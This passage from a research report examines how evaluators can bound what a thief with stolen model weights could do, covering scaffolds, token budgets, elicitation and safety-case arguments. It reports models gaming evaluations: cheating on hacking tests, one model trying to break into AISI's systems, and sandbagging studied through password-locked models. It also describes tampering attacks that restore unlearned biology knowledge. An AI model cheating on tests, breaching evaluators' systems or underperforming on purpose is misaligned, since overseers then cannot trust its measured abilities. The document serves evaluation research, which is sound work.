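With p = 10% and q = 50%, the attacker's chance of eventually succeeding is about 18%, even with unlimited attempts. If the defenders notice only one failure in ten, it rises to about 53%. Against a copied program, q is zero and the attacker gets in eventually. A thief's computing budget therefore matters much less against an alert defender than in a test that starts afresh after each failure.

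The thief could get around this by gathering information about the target, building a copy and practising on it before attacking once. The practice challenges in the Princeton study roughly represent this approach. A criminal who doesn't care which company they break into can also make one attempt at each of a thousand companies. A state targeting one particular network can't do that, but it can put much more work into the copy.

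Most hacking tests are closer to the copied program. The Last Ones, AISI's simulated 32-step attack on a company network, would take a human expert about 20 hours. According to *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, AISI's simulated networks have no active defenders, and models are not penalized for setting off alarms. A thief using a model against a well-defended company should therefore expect less success than the model has in these tests.

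### Whether a better scaffold still helps

Scaffolds made a large difference to older models. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey, collects results on SWE-bench, which tests whether models can fix faults in real software. GPT-4o solved between 23% and 39% of the tasks, depending on the scaffold. For Claude Opus 4 and 4.5, the range was only 73% to 78%, and some of that variation comes from the difference between the two models.

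Such comparisons are hard to interpret because a model's score also changes from one run of the same test to the next. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (Liu and Han, 2026) measured both effects by running seven models in three popular coding scaffolds (also called harnesses) and repeating many of the runs unchanged. Changing the scaffold typically altered the result on 13% of the 45 hardest tasks, and so did rerunning the same scaffold. On a larger set of tasks, Liu and Han could rule out a difference of more than 5 points in eight of 12 comparisons between two scaffolds.

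There were exceptions. A scaffold called OpenCode scored 8 to 9 points below the other two with one Qwen model, apparently because it didn't let the model continue answers that had reached a length limit. With a DeepSeek model, OpenCode scored 14 points above one of the others on the hardest tasks. No scaffold was consistently best, so an evaluator can't assume that the best scaffold for one model will suit another.

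METR also found no significant difference when it moved Claude Opus 4.5 from ReAct to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding scaffold, and GPT-5 from Triframe to OpenAI's Codex. However, *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) reports that on SWE-bench Pro, a harder programming test, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% in a standard scaffold and 55.4% in Claude Code. Repeated runs varied by 6 points in earlier research on the original SWE-bench, so this larger difference may well be real. Harder tasks might leave more room for a good scaffold to help.

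These results are about programming, and there is less evidence about hacking. *Cochise* (2026), which presents a scaffold for testing network security, cites reports that simple scaffolds are enough for leading models and that smaller models benefit from more structure. Mayoral-Vilches, Balassone and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Cybersecurity SuperIntelligence (CSI)*, ran a mid-strength model in five scaffolds on 33 Cybench challenges. The model solved between 7 and 15, depending on the scaffold. Across four of the scaffolds, it solved 17 different challenges, and this rose to 19 when agents in those four worked at the same time and shared what they found.

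The researchers, most of whom work for the security company Alias Robotics, conclude that a combination of different scaffolds is best. That may be right, but the lead is only two challenges (19 against 17), and they don't report repeating the runs to check it. Four agents also get four chances at each challenge, so some of their advantage over a single agent comes from having more attempts (pass@k). The researchers deliberately avoided a leading model because it would have solved the easier challenges in any scaffold and hidden the differences. A thief with a leading model would therefore probably gain less from combining scaffolds.

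A scaffold can affect cost much more than success rate. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* reports that the number of tokens per solved task differed by up to 40 times between scaffolds, while success rates differed by at most 8 points. Gundlach, Brown and colleagues analysed published results for 18 models and found cases in which one scaffold reached the same accuracy as another for about a hundredth of the price. A thief on a fixed budget could make four times as many attempts with a scaffold that costs a quarter as much to run.

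### Finding a fair scaffold for the test

The thief may not have the scaffold in which the developer trained the model. Liu and Han cite research in which models fine-tuned in one scaffold lost as much as 29 points when moved to another. But in their own tests, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 95% in Claude Code and 93% in each of the two other scaffolds, so this doesn't seem a serious obstacle for a strong general model. The scaffold may also leak, and Gundlach and colleagues note that the code behind Claude Code accidentally became public in March. Evaluators should assume that a thief can get the developer's scaffold or build one nearly as good.

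Faulty connections between the model, the scaffold and the test can lower scores much more than a mediocre scaffold design. In one comparison that Liu and Han cite, the same scaffold scored 19% with a minimal connection to the test and 73% with a complete one. METR reviewed failed runs and found correct answers that its scoring program had rejected because of extra spaces or line breaks. A thief would notice and fix such problems, so evaluators need to read the records of failed runs before accepting a low score.

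Tools can also make a score too high. When Liu and Han first let agents use the internet, DeepSeek and Qwen models downloaded the published solution in 71% of their attempts. Liu and Han discarded those runs and cut off internet access. A thief can look up published solutions too, but there are none for flaws that are still unknown.

To find a model's maximum capability, Gundlach and colleagues recommend running it in several scaffolds and taking the best result. This is sensible, but the best of several scores is partly luck, so evaluators should choose the scaffold on one set of tasks and measure the score on another.

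### How success grows with spending

Kassianik, Nelson and Singer (2026), in *Beyond Success Rate*, measured how much extra spending helps on 39 Cybench challenges. They ran each model three times per challenge, with a limit of $2.10 per attempt. They then rescored the same attempts, counting any that had cost more than $0.80 as failures.

| Model | Solved with $0.80 per attempt | Solved with $2.10 per attempt | Gain in points (95% interval) |
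|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 91.5% | 94.0% | 2.6 (0.0 to 6.0) |
| DeepSeek v4 Flash | 76.1% | 86.3% | 10.3 (4.3 to 17.1) |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 55.6% | 74.4% | 18.8 (10.3 to 29.1) |

GPT-5.5 gained little from a larger budget because it had already solved nearly every challenge with a small one. DeepSeek v4 Flash, a low-cost open-weight model, did well by persisting. It used its tools about 145 times per attempt on average, compared with 21 for GPT-5.5, and solved some challenges after more than 800 uses. Claude Fable 5 refused in all 117 attempts, so no budget would have helped it.

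Extra spending doesn't help with every task. Kassianik and colleagues also had models investigate a recorded break-in from the defender's side, and doubling DeepSeek v4 Flash's budget raised its score by less than a point. Models that had missed the important evidence often spent the extra money on more searches that didn't help.

AISI has tested much larger budgets, counting both the tokens the model reads and those it writes. An agent rereads its history at every turn, and in the tests by Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues, one scaffold had the model read about 70 tokens for each one it wrote. Rereading text that the server has already processed takes little compute, so budgets of tens of millions of tokens take less compute than they might seem to.

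AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, published in March 2026, describes tests on separate hacking tasks with up to 50 million tokens per attempt. Each doubling of the token budget raised the success rate by roughly the same number of percentage points. About 8% of the tasks could be solved with 50 million tokens but not with 10 million. An attempt cost about $10 on average and always less than $60.

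The token budget matters most for long tasks. AISI estimates a model's time horizon, which is how long a human expert would take on tasks the model completes 80% of the time. In AISI's *More compute, more capability*, the best models' time horizon on hacking tasks is roughly 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens and 14 hours with 50 million. Agents generally need thousands of tokens for a task that takes a person a minute, millions for an hour's work and billions for a week's. A fixed budget therefore prevents agents from finishing long tasks, such as real attacks on company networks, before it affects shorter ones.

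The results on The Last Ones fit this. No model completed the full attack with fewer than 30 million tokens. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, given up to 100 million tokens, completed it in three of ten attempts and got through 22 of the 32 steps on average. Its progress was still increasing at that limit. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a later version of the model completed The Last Ones in six of ten attempts. That version also completed Cooling Tower, a simulated attack on industrial equipment that no model had finished before, in three of ten attempts.

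A thief with a fixed number of tokens must also choose between one long attempt and several short ones. McFadyen and colleagues compared the two on TerminalBench, a set of tasks that a model carries out by typing commands. With a budget of 10 million tokens, models solved 72% of the tasks when they split the budget among ten attempts and 66% when they used it all on one. Below about 5 million tokens, ten attempts did worse than one because each was too short to make progress. Newer models gained less from splitting the budget, and Claude Opus 4.6 did better with a single long attempt. Someone who stole a leading model might therefore do best with a modest number of very long attempts, in which case a test with many short ones would underestimate what the thief could do.

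### Raising the budget until results level off

Wei and colleagues recommend that evaluators increase the number of attempts and turns until the results stop improving, and show that they have stopped. McFadyen and colleagues give a way to check. They compare the score at the full token budget with the score at half of it:

growth = (score at full budget − score at half budget) ÷ log<sub>10</sub>(2).

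Dividing the gain from the last doubling by log<sub>10</sub>(2), which is about 0.3, converts it into points per tenfold increase in tokens. They treat anything below 1 point as little remaining growth. If a model scores 60% with 25 million tokens and 63% with 50 million, its growth is 3 ÷ 0.3, or about 10 points per tenfold increase, so it is clearly still improving.

This standard is demanding. AISI's set has 71 hacking tasks with five attempts at each, or 355 attempts in total. Staying below 1 point means that at most one of those attempts can succeed in the second half of the budget. All ten models that AISI tested on this set were still improving too quickly at 50 million tokens. On The Last Ones, three of five models were still improving at 100 million. The later version of Mythos Preview had levelled off by then, at an average that was high but short of full completion.

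Results can also level off for reasons that wouldn't stop a thief, such as a scaffold that limits turns or time, or handles memory badly. Evaluators can look for the cause by checking how failed attempts ended. When McFadyen and colleagues gave models no feedback on their answers, about a third of the attempts on TerminalBench ended because the tokens ran out, and a larger budget might have helped. On SWE-Bench Pro, 92% ended because the model kept submitting essentially the same answer. More tokens would do little for those attempts, but a different scaffold or new instructions might help.

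A score that stays at zero is even less informative. Counting only complete attacks on The Last Ones would have shown no improvement from 1 million tokens to almost 30 million, even though the number of steps completed rose over that range. Scores also level off when a model solves nearly every task, because the test is too easy. Mythos Preview completed all six of AISI's longest separate hacking tasks every time, even with only 2.5 million tokens, so those tasks couldn't measure how much more the model might be able to do.

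The most convincing check is to raise the budget well past the point where results seem to flatten. When results for Claude Opus 4.5 in Claude Code had not clearly levelled off at 8 million tokens, METR quadrupled the token budget, which hardly changed the estimate. Evaluators also need to raise the number of attempts this way, since a model can stop benefiting from longer attempts and still benefit from more of them.

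How many attempts evaluators need to run depends on the thief's budget. At AISI's average of $10 per attempt, the small group could afford about 1,000 long attempts and the funded team tens of thousands, far more than the five or ten per task that evaluators might run. If evaluators can't pay for enough attempts to see the results level off, their best score is only a lower limit on what the thief could achieve, and they have to extrapolate from it.

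## Estimating how much the evaluators missed

Even evaluators who remove a model's refusals, train it and pay for long attempts will probably miss some of what it can do. The size of this elicitation gap depends on the thief. The small group may get less out of the model than professional evaluators did, which leaves no gap to allow for, but a state programme may get much more. *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (2026) concludes that a developer's capability test gives only a lower bound on what other people could do with the model.

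Nobody can directly measure how much evaluators missed, because they would have included anything they knew about in the score. The evidence comes from later teams that scored higher than earlier ones, and from experiments in which researchers knew a model's true ability in advance.

### Why first scores are often too low

*Evaluating AI cyber capabilities with crowdsourced elicitation* (Petrov and Volkov, 2025) collects cases in which a second team did far better than the first. Meta had reported that models succeeded on 5% of a set of tests that involved exploiting a common kind of memory error in software, and on 24% of a harder set. Google's Project Zero, a security research team, raised these figures to 100% and 76% with straightforward changes to the agent.

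Most of these gains come from more effort and better tools. *Hacking CTFs with Plain Agents* (Turtayev, Petrov and colleagues, 2024) used 85 of the high-school challenges in InterCode CTF. OpenAI's GPT-4o solved 30% of them in one attempt and 50% in ten with the original scaffold. After five weeks of improvements to the scaffold, it solved about 92% in five attempts. The paper's headline comparison, 95% against the 29% that Google DeepMind had reported, is weaker evidence about elicitation because DeepMind had tested a different model.

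The original scaffold cut off each command's output after 500 characters and stopped after ten turns, often when the model had found the flag but not yet submitted it. No single repair accounts for the improvement, since removing any one feature from the finished scaffold lost only 2 to 8 of the 81 challenges it had solved. An evaluator who fixes only the most obvious problem may therefore still greatly underestimate what the model can do.

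Tools can also suit one test and not another. Petrov and Volkov entered three agents in a hacking competition with 62 challenges, and their best agent solved 5. An outside team's agent solved 20. About two thirds of the challenges required communicating with another machine, which Petrov and Volkov had not designed their scaffold to do.

Evaluators may lack knowledge of the subject as well. AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* points out that attackers differ in how much expertise they have for writing good prompts and judging the answers. The same is true of evaluators. A team without a virologist might ask questions no virologist would ask, or accept a vague answer as the best the model can do. It might also train the model on unsuitable data, which was one of METR's concerns about the gpt-oss study.

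Some tests are broken. Turtayev and colleagues left out 12 InterCode challenges because they relied on web pages no longer available. No model could have solved them, so keeping them would have lowered every score.

Other failures come from a model's habits. When METR ran GPT-5 in OpenAI's Codex scaffold, the model often finished by offering further help, although there was no user. Claude Opus 4.5 once completed a four-step plan, found that its solution was poor and submitted it anyway. A model may also underperform on purpose during elicitation, which *Exploration Hacking* (Jang, Falck and colleagues, 2026) investigates.

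### Recovering a skill that researchers had hidden

One way to find out what an elicitation method misses is to hide a skill in a model and see whether the method recovers it. Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues did this in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024), using models of about 7 billion parameters. They trained each model to do its best when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model otherwise, then tried to recover the skill without the password. Because they knew how well the model did with the password, they could tell how much of the skill each method had recovered.

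Fine-tuning on a single good worked example was often enough to recover most of the hidden skill in tasks with long answers, such as writing programs. Multiple-choice questions took a few hundred examples, perhaps because each answer gives the model so little to learn from. Training on one branch of mathematics restored performance in the others, and training on one subject sometimes unlocked subjects that the researchers had hidden behind different passwords. Putting worked examples in the prompt, without training, didn't help.

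The method worked less well when the examples were poor. Greenblatt and colleagues trained the models on answers from Llama 7B, a weaker model. The trained models did better than Llama 7B but often remained well below their hidden level, and more examples didn't close the gap. Evaluators whose scientists are less skilled than the thief's could likewise train the model on mediocre examples, see its score level off and wrongly conclude that they had reached its limit.

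Reinforcement learning needs someone who can judge answers, even if they can't write them. It recovered most of the hidden skill in programming and in finding mistakes in code, provided the model's visible performance was good enough to begin with. It often failed in mathematics because the locked models were imitating a weak model that hardly ever succeeded, so there were too few good answers to reinforce.

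Skills that nobody deliberately hid may be harder to find. Greenblatt and colleagues had trained their models to perform well with the password, which probably made good answers easier to elicit than usual. In a separate experiment with tiny models, a skill took two to four times as many examples to recover if it had been password-locked from the start of training rather than afterwards. The study also leaves out what a thief could add by giving the model tools or teaching it something new. An elicitation method that passes this test could therefore still miss a lot, though one that fails is clearly too weak.

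*The Elicitation Game* (Hofstätter et al., 2025) compared several techniques on password-locked models, including putting examples in the prompt, training the model not to refuse, and supervised fine-tuning. According to Jang and colleagues' summary, the methods based on fine-tuning were generally the most effective. Both studies therefore suggest that evaluators who only write prompts will miss more than those who also train the model.

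### Whether tampering predicts untried attacks

Prompting and training can produce very different results when a developer has tried to remove knowledge from a model. In *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) used eight unlearning methods to suppress knowledge of potentially dangerous biology in Llama 3 8B. They then tried to recover it with five attacks that changed only the prompt and six that tampered with the model's weights or internal activity.

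The original model scored 70% on a multiple-choice biology test. The best version from each unlearning method scored between 24% and 32%, and guessing would give about 25%. The best prompt attack on each of these versions raised the score to between 27% and 39%. For seven of the eight methods, the best tampering attack raised it to between 57% and 71%. The eighth version reached only 36%, but it could hardly write fluently. An evaluator who could only send prompts would have underestimated a thief's score on the other seven by 23 to 40 points. The fine-tuning attacks also took little compute or data, with no more than 16 steps and 128 examples.

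Che and colleagues tested whether tampering could also help evaluators anticipate prompt attacks that nobody had tried yet. They compared the better of two kinds of fine-tuning attack with the best of the five prompt attacks on 65 models, most of them saved at different stages of unlearning. Fine-tuning did at least as well on 64 of them. Researchers from AISI then ran a private attack that the rest of the team had not seen, and fine-tuning matched or beat it on 60 of the 65.

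This is encouraging for a developer worried about its customers, who can only send prompts. If fine-tuning recovers little, an untried prompt will probably recover little too. But the 65 models all come from one original, and many are versions of each other, so 60 out of 65 isn't a reliable estimate of how often the rule would hold for a new model.

The study is less helpful for estimating what a thief could do, because a thief can tamper with the model too. It doesn't show that untried tampering attacks would be no more effective than the ones evaluators have tried. The fine-tuning attacks also varied considerably in which models they worked on. Evaluators should therefore run several and use the best result for each model, but they shouldn't assume it is the best anyone could get.

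### Sorting failures by how easily a thief could fix them

Evaluators can't fix every weakness in a model before a deadline. In its March guidelines, METR (2024) suggests doing some basic elicitation, then sorting the remaining failures by how easily more work would fix them. The aim is to estimate, without doing all that work, what moderate further effort could achieve. The guidelines give model theft as one reason to make this estimate.

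| Kind of failure | Example | What METR recommends |
|---|---|---|
| Spurious | The model refuses, or a software bug cuts off its instructions | Fix it and run the task again, or count the task as solved |
| Real | The model misunderstands a difficult technical idea | Try to fix it on practice tasks, but let any failures in the final test stand |
| Tradeoff | The model checks its work so carefully that it runs out of tokens | Treat it as spurious, or try to fix it on practice tasks first |

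Suppose a model solves 40 of 100 tasks, and 25 of its 60 failures are spurious. If the evaluators fix the problems behind those failures and the model then solves 15 of the 25 tasks, its score rises from 40% to 55%. If the evaluators have no time to repeat the runs and count all 25 as solved, the score is 65%. This is probably too high, but a cautious evaluator may prefer it to an estimate that is too low.

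METR also lists warning signs. A model that often fails easy tasks may need better elicitation. Scores of 0, 9, 1, 2, 0 and 8 out of ten on repeated runs of one task suggest that something is crashing or that the instructions are ambiguous. If the total score falls considerably after evaluators discard or repeat runs because of technical faults, they may be making the model look weaker on purpose. METR recommends having outsiders read the records of failed runs to check how the evaluators classified them.

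METR described these recommendations as informed guesses and had not yet used them in a full evaluation. The categories also depend on who is trying to fix the problem. An evaluator with two weeks might reasonably call a misunderstanding of protein chemistry a real failure, but the funded team has a year and its own scientists, and might correct it with further training.

### How much extra work has added

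Alongside the guidelines, METR (2024) published measurements of how much further training and better scaffolding had improved GPT-4. METR tested it on 195 tasks in programming, research and answering questions, few of them dangerous. In a simple scaffold, the raw model solved 5% of the tasks, and the version OpenAI had trained to follow instructions and use tools solved 30%. METR then put considerable effort into better prompts, more tools and a second model that chose the best of eight possible actions at each step. The score rose to 38%, but the increase was within the margin of error.

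Most of the gain had therefore come from OpenAI's own training. An evaluator who tests a model before that training is complete could badly underestimate what the finished model can do. METR thought it might be hard to improve a finished model much further, but it could fine-tune GPT-4 only through OpenAI's service. A thief with the weights could change the model more thoroughly.

METR's later comparison of its own scaffolds with specialised ones, described in the previous section, fits this view. When METR repeatedly resampled the results to allow for chance, Claude Code beat the simpler scaffold in 50.7% of the samples, close to the 50% expected if the two were equally good.

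Some evidence points the other way. Starace (2026), in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, tested five models in three scaffolds on GAIA, a set of questions that require searching the web, reading files and reasoning in several steps. On the harder questions, the choice of scaffold changed Claude Opus 4.7's score by 28 percentage points, more than it changed the score of either of the two smaller Claude models. Starace had predicted that stronger models would depend less on the scaffold, but the results didn't support this.

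The 28-point difference excludes attempts that a software fault interrupted. Counting them as failures reduces the difference to 14 points. The simplest scaffold also had somewhat different tools from the other two, which may explain part of its lower score. GPT-5.5's score varied by only 6 points across scaffolds, so the scaffold's effect seems to depend on the particular model as much as on how strong it is.

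The gap also depends on how much computing each attempt gets. AISI found that newer models gain more from large token budgets. It estimated that hacking ability had been growing about 60% faster when it allowed 50 million tokens per task than when it allowed 2.5 million. An evaluator who keeps the same small budget will therefore tend to miss more with each generation of models. For the same reason, a gap measured on last year's model is only a rough guide to the gap for this year's.

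### When a red team can stand in for a thief

A red team is a group of people who play the attacker. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* explains when a red team's results can serve as an upper limit on what real attackers could do. It argues that a red team at least as skilled and well equipped as the attackers should get at least as much out of the model. In its example, 100 full-time contractors stand in for terrorists acting alone. The contractors probably outnumber all such terrorists and have more skill. If other people publish a better way of training models, the contractors can use it too.

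The argument is persuasive for the small group in this report's profiles, whose members can only run existing software, but much weaker for the funded team. According to Starace, METR spent two to three weeks of an engineer's time tuning scaffolds for two of its models, and less on the others. Three weeks is about 120 hours, while ten engineers working for a year have about 19,000, or 160 times as many. A hundred contractors could match that total in five weeks, but they would still be at a disadvantage. People often need the result of one experiment before they can plan the next, and a five-week project has no time for a second month-long training run.

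However, an agent's performance doesn't depend only on how many hours people spend improving it. In a smaller hacking competition that Petrov and Volkov organised, one team spent about 500 hours on its agent and a single participant spent 17. Both agents solved 19 of the 20 challenges. The challenges may have been too easy to show what the extra work achieved, but skilled people can clearly find the main improvements quickly.

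A lack of rare expertise is harder to make up for. A hundred good biologists may not notice that an unusual answer is correct if only a few dozen people in the world could tell. They also can't write the examples that would bring out the model's skill, the problem Greenblatt and colleagues ran into with Llama 7B. Unless a red team has at least one person with the relevant expertise, its failure is weak evidence about what a state programme could do. For some kinds of weapons work, states may employ everyone who has that expertise.

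Redwood Research also assumes that the model and the available methods stay fixed, or that the developer keeps the model secure on its servers and repeats the tests as methods improve. While the model is secure, the developer can respond if the results get worse. After a theft, it can repeat the tests but can't take the model back.

A leak to many people weakens the comparison further, because only one of them has to succeed. Suppose each of 100 groups independently has a 2% chance of finding a big improvement. The chance that at least one of them finds it is

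1 − 0.98<sup>100</sup> ≈ 87%.

A red team as good as any one of those groups would probably miss it. Redwood Research accepts that no red team could substitute for all machine-learning researchers.

### Scores that are too high

Evaluators can also overestimate a model, for example if it saw the answers during training. Turtayev and colleagues became suspicious when one of their agents offered flags that belonged to other challenges. They asked an agent to submit flags without working on the problems, and it got 9 of the 85 right. Seven of those challenges may just have been easy, since the agent needed only one or two turns. They thought some of the challenges had probably been in the training data, but couldn't prove it or say how much it had raised the scores.

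AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that every model AISI checked tried to cheat in some of its hacking tests by looking for the answer in places the rules forbid. The rates ranged from 7.8% of runs for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4, according to The Decoder. In one test, which was impossible because AISI had set it up wrongly, the model ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's systems. Asking the models afterwards didn't reliably reveal cheating, so AISI reads through the records of its tests before publishing the results.

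Cheating can make a result almost meaningless. METR (2026) tried to estimate the length of software task that GPT-5.6 Sol could complete, and its estimate ranged from 11.3 hours to more than 270 depending on how it treated cheating, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*. An evaluator who accepted the higher figure could overestimate the model by a factor of 24. But breaking into a test system takes some hacking skill, which a thief might want. Evaluators shouldn't count the task as solved, but they should record how the model broke in.

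Evaluators make a less visible error when they test a model on an easy substitute for the real task. Che and colleagues measured biological knowledge with multiple-choice questions, but a model that answers them all correctly may still be unable to guide someone through an experiment. In the virus study described earlier, AI helped people write better protocols, but a larger trial found no significant benefit in the laboratory. Better elicitation would raise scores on such tests without making the tests better at predicting real harm.

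Evaluators should correct for overestimates and underestimates separately, because the two may not cancel out. A test could include leaked answers, which raise the score, and also stop the model too early, which lowers it, and nobody would know which error was larger. METR recommends excluding a task only when there is specific evidence that the model memorised the answer, because evaluators could otherwise dismiss any worrying success as a fluke.

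### Asking a second team to beat the first

METR's guidelines ask evaluators to declare that they know of no easy way to improve the score dramatically. The guidelines also suggest having another team try to improve it, which is probably the most direct check available.

1. The first team finishes its work, records the hours and computing it used, and saves its results for each task.
2. A second team, preferably with different expertise, gets the same model and practice tasks, but not the first team's methods. It has at least as much time, and the same number of attempts and tokens per task in the final test.
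3. Both teams run their best version on test tasks that neither has seen. A third person checks the records for cheating and faulty scoring.
4. The teams then share their methods and try to produce a combined version that beats both.
5. The evaluators report the gain at each stage, including attempts that added nothing.

Equal numbers of attempts matter because the second team could otherwise win just by trying more often. The tasks that each team solved can also give a rough idea of what both missed. Suppose the first team's version solves 50 of 100 tasks, the second team's solves 60, and 40 of these are the same. Together they have solved 70. The second team solved 40 of the first team's 50, or 80%. If its 60 tasks are also 80% of everything the model could solve, the total is

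60 ÷ 0.8 = 75,

so about five solvable tasks remain undiscovered. Ecologists estimate the size of animal populations in much the same way. The estimate is probably too low here, since both teams will tend to solve the easy tasks and miss the hard ones. It also can't detect something that neither team had the knowledge or equipment to try.

A small gain means little if the second team wasn't very good. Evaluators can test the team by giving it a password-locked model and seeing how much of the hidden skill the team recovers. METR suggests a similar test for the whole evaluation.

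Finding a second team may be difficult. Petrov and Volkov offered $7,500 in prizes for their smaller competition and invited nine start-ups that build AI hacking tools. None accepted, though a tenth start-up and three individuals entered without an invitation. Petrov and Volkov had picked challenges expecting AI to solve about half of them, but four of the seven agents solved 19 out of 20. Open competitions like this can reveal better methods cheaply, but only with models and tasks that are safe to share. A second team testing a helpful-only copy of a leading model would have to work inside the developer's own security, or at a government institute with equally strong protection.

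## Turning test scores into a ceiling

The methods described so far measure scores the model has already reached, but a ceiling is a claim about any higher scores it could reach, including with methods nobody has thought of yet.

Let m be one complete way of using the stolen model, with its training, tools, instructions and number of attempts, and let S(m) be the resulting score. Then

ceiling = the highest S(m) over every m the thief can afford by the stated date,

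measured score = the highest S(m) over every m the evaluators tried.

If the thief has the budget for everything the evaluators tried, the measured score is a lower bound on the ceiling, with two exceptions. The highest of many noisy scores may be partly due to luck, and evaluators with private data or rare experts may get more out of the model than a weak thief could.

A lower bound is enough to show that a model has reached a threshold, but to show that a stolen model would stay below one, a developer needs an upper bound, which is a number the ceiling cannot exceed. The five main ways to argue for an upper bound each add an assumption that the tests don't check.

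### Inability arguments

Developers make this kind of claim in safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) sketches one built on an inability argument, which is that the system poses no unacceptable risk because it could not cause serious harm even if it tried. The sketch divides this argument into several capability limits and gives evidence that the system stays within each.

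Some safety arguments no longer hold once someone steals the weights. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) gives an example of a system that could cause serious harm but whose controls prevent it, assuming nobody steals the weights. An inability argument claims that the system cannot cause serious harm however anyone modifies or uses it. Taken literally, that covers thieves with unlimited money and time. Nobody could show this, so a claim about one specified thief is more realistic.

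*Safety Cases* (2024) sets out what the full argument requires. A red team lists the ways people could cause unacceptable harm with an unrestricted model. It then designs proxy tasks so that a model that fails them could not carry out any of those plans. The model must fail these tasks even after fine-tuning. The developer must also argue that fine-tuning reliably brings out the relevant skills, that the model will remain incapable as people modify it, and that the red team is about as good as real attackers at thinking of plans. Testing directly shows only that the model failed the tasks. The other claims need separate support, and providing it is most of the difficulty.

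### Outmatching the thief

The most direct way to set an upper bound on what a thief could do with the model is to have it tested by evaluators who have more of every resource than the thief. A professional red team can plausibly claim that advantage over the small group, but hardly over a state programme. The evaluators must be ahead on each resource separately, so if they have ten times the funded team's money but no virologist, they have not outmatched it in biology.

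Even better experts may not be enough, because a model's best way of doing a task may differ from a person's. Redwood Research notes that agents in RE-Bench, a test of AI research engineering, checked their score about eight times as often as the human participants did. Evaluators who train a model to imitate excellent human work could therefore get less from it than a thief who uses reinforcement learning to let it find its own approach. To outmatch the thief, evaluators need to be at least as good at each method the thief might use.

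The argument also has an expiry date, because evaluators can't test methods that a thief will only have in two years' time.

### Staying below a model already judged safe

OpenAI decided to release gpt-oss partly because Wallace and colleagues found that the retrained model mostly scored below o3, which OpenAI had already judged to be under its "High" threshold. This approach is attractive because nobody has to say what score would be dangerous, as long as a similar or stronger model has turned out not to be dangerous.

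The argument depends on how carefully the developer judged the stronger model. Wallace and colleagues used a helpful-only version of o3 for the biology tests. For the hacking tests they used the ordinary version, because it refused only 0.7% of the time. They did not give o3 the extra biology and hacking training that they gave gpt-oss. Judging o3 safe on OpenAI's servers doesn't establish that it would be safe in the hands of someone who could retrain it.

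The comparison also has a logical gap, because the retrained gpt-oss's score is only a lower bound on what an attacker could get from the model. The score is below o3's, but a better attack might raise it above o3's. The comparison gives a level that the developer considers safe, but showing that the thief couldn't exceed that level still requires one of the other arguments.

Wallace and colleagues warn that a series of open releases, each only slightly stronger than what is already available, could gradually raise the frontier to a dangerous level. They recommend considering absolute risk as well as marginal risk.

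The biggest problem with applying this argument to theft is that a state would most want to steal the developer's strongest model, and the developer has no stronger model that it has already judged safe. The argument can therefore help with older or smaller models, but hardly ever with the most attractive target.

### Extrapolating repeated attempts

If evaluators can't afford as many attempts as the thief, they can fit a curve to the attempts they made and extend it. Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Monkeys*, did this for problems in mathematics and programming, with up to 10,000 attempts at each. Many of their results for pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, roughly follow

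pass@k ≈ exp(a k<sup>−b</sup>),

where exp is the exponential function, a is negative and b is positive. With one attempt, k<sup>−b</sup> is 1, so the success rate is exp(a). As k grows, k<sup>−b</sup> shrinks towards zero and the success rate rises towards 100%. Wei and colleagues print the same formula but state that a and b are both typically negative, which would make success less likely with more attempts. The slip may come from Brown and colleagues, who write the exponent without the minus sign, so that their b has to be negative. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) confirms the direction: the negative logarithm of the success rate falls as the number of attempts rises.

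This curve cannot level off below a threshold, because it always ends at 100%. Brown and colleagues point out that any model that gives every possible text some chance of appearing would solve every problem if it had unlimited attempts. A ceiling therefore makes sense only for a stated number of attempts, and the score can depend heavily on that number. A DeepSeek model solved 15.9% of one set of software problems with one attempt at each and 56% with 250.

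Wallace and colleagues used a different curve for professional-level hacking challenges:

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>, with n = k<sup>α</sup>.

p is the chance of success in one attempt. If attempts were independent, α would be 1 and n would equal k. A smaller α allows for attempts that repeat the same mistakes. If α were 0.5, for example, 100 attempts would be equivalent to only 10 independent ones. Wallace and colleagues fitted this curve to their results and estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75% of the set. They call the method naive. They think well-resourced attackers could manage that many attempts when searching copied software for flaws, but that needing so many would probably deter anyone trying to stay unnoticed on a live system.

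The estimate depends heavily on the choice of curve. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model solves 20% of tasks in one attempt and 45% in ten. Both formulas can match these results exactly, but they then separate:

| Attempts per task | exp(a k<sup>−b</sup>) | 1 − (1 − p)<sup>n</sup> |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% |
| 10 | 45% | 45% |
| 100 | 67% | 80% |
| 1,000 | 82% | 99% |

To solve 75% of the tasks, the model would need about 286 attempts according to one curve and about 71 according to the other. If the threshold were 90%, an evaluator could use the same data to conclude that a thief with 1,000 attempts would stay below it or go well past it, depending on the curve.

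### How far the counts can be trusted

Better statistics help somewhat. Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*, found that the usual way of fitting these curves predicts poorly from small samples. It treats the success rates at 5, 6 and 7 attempts as independent evidence, although they come from the same attempts. Their alternative assumes that the tasks' success rates follow a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1, and fits it to the number of successes on each task. They also give more attempts to the hardest tasks, since those determine the overall success rate when k is large. Their predictions were closer than those of older methods to the results of 10,000 real attempts per task.

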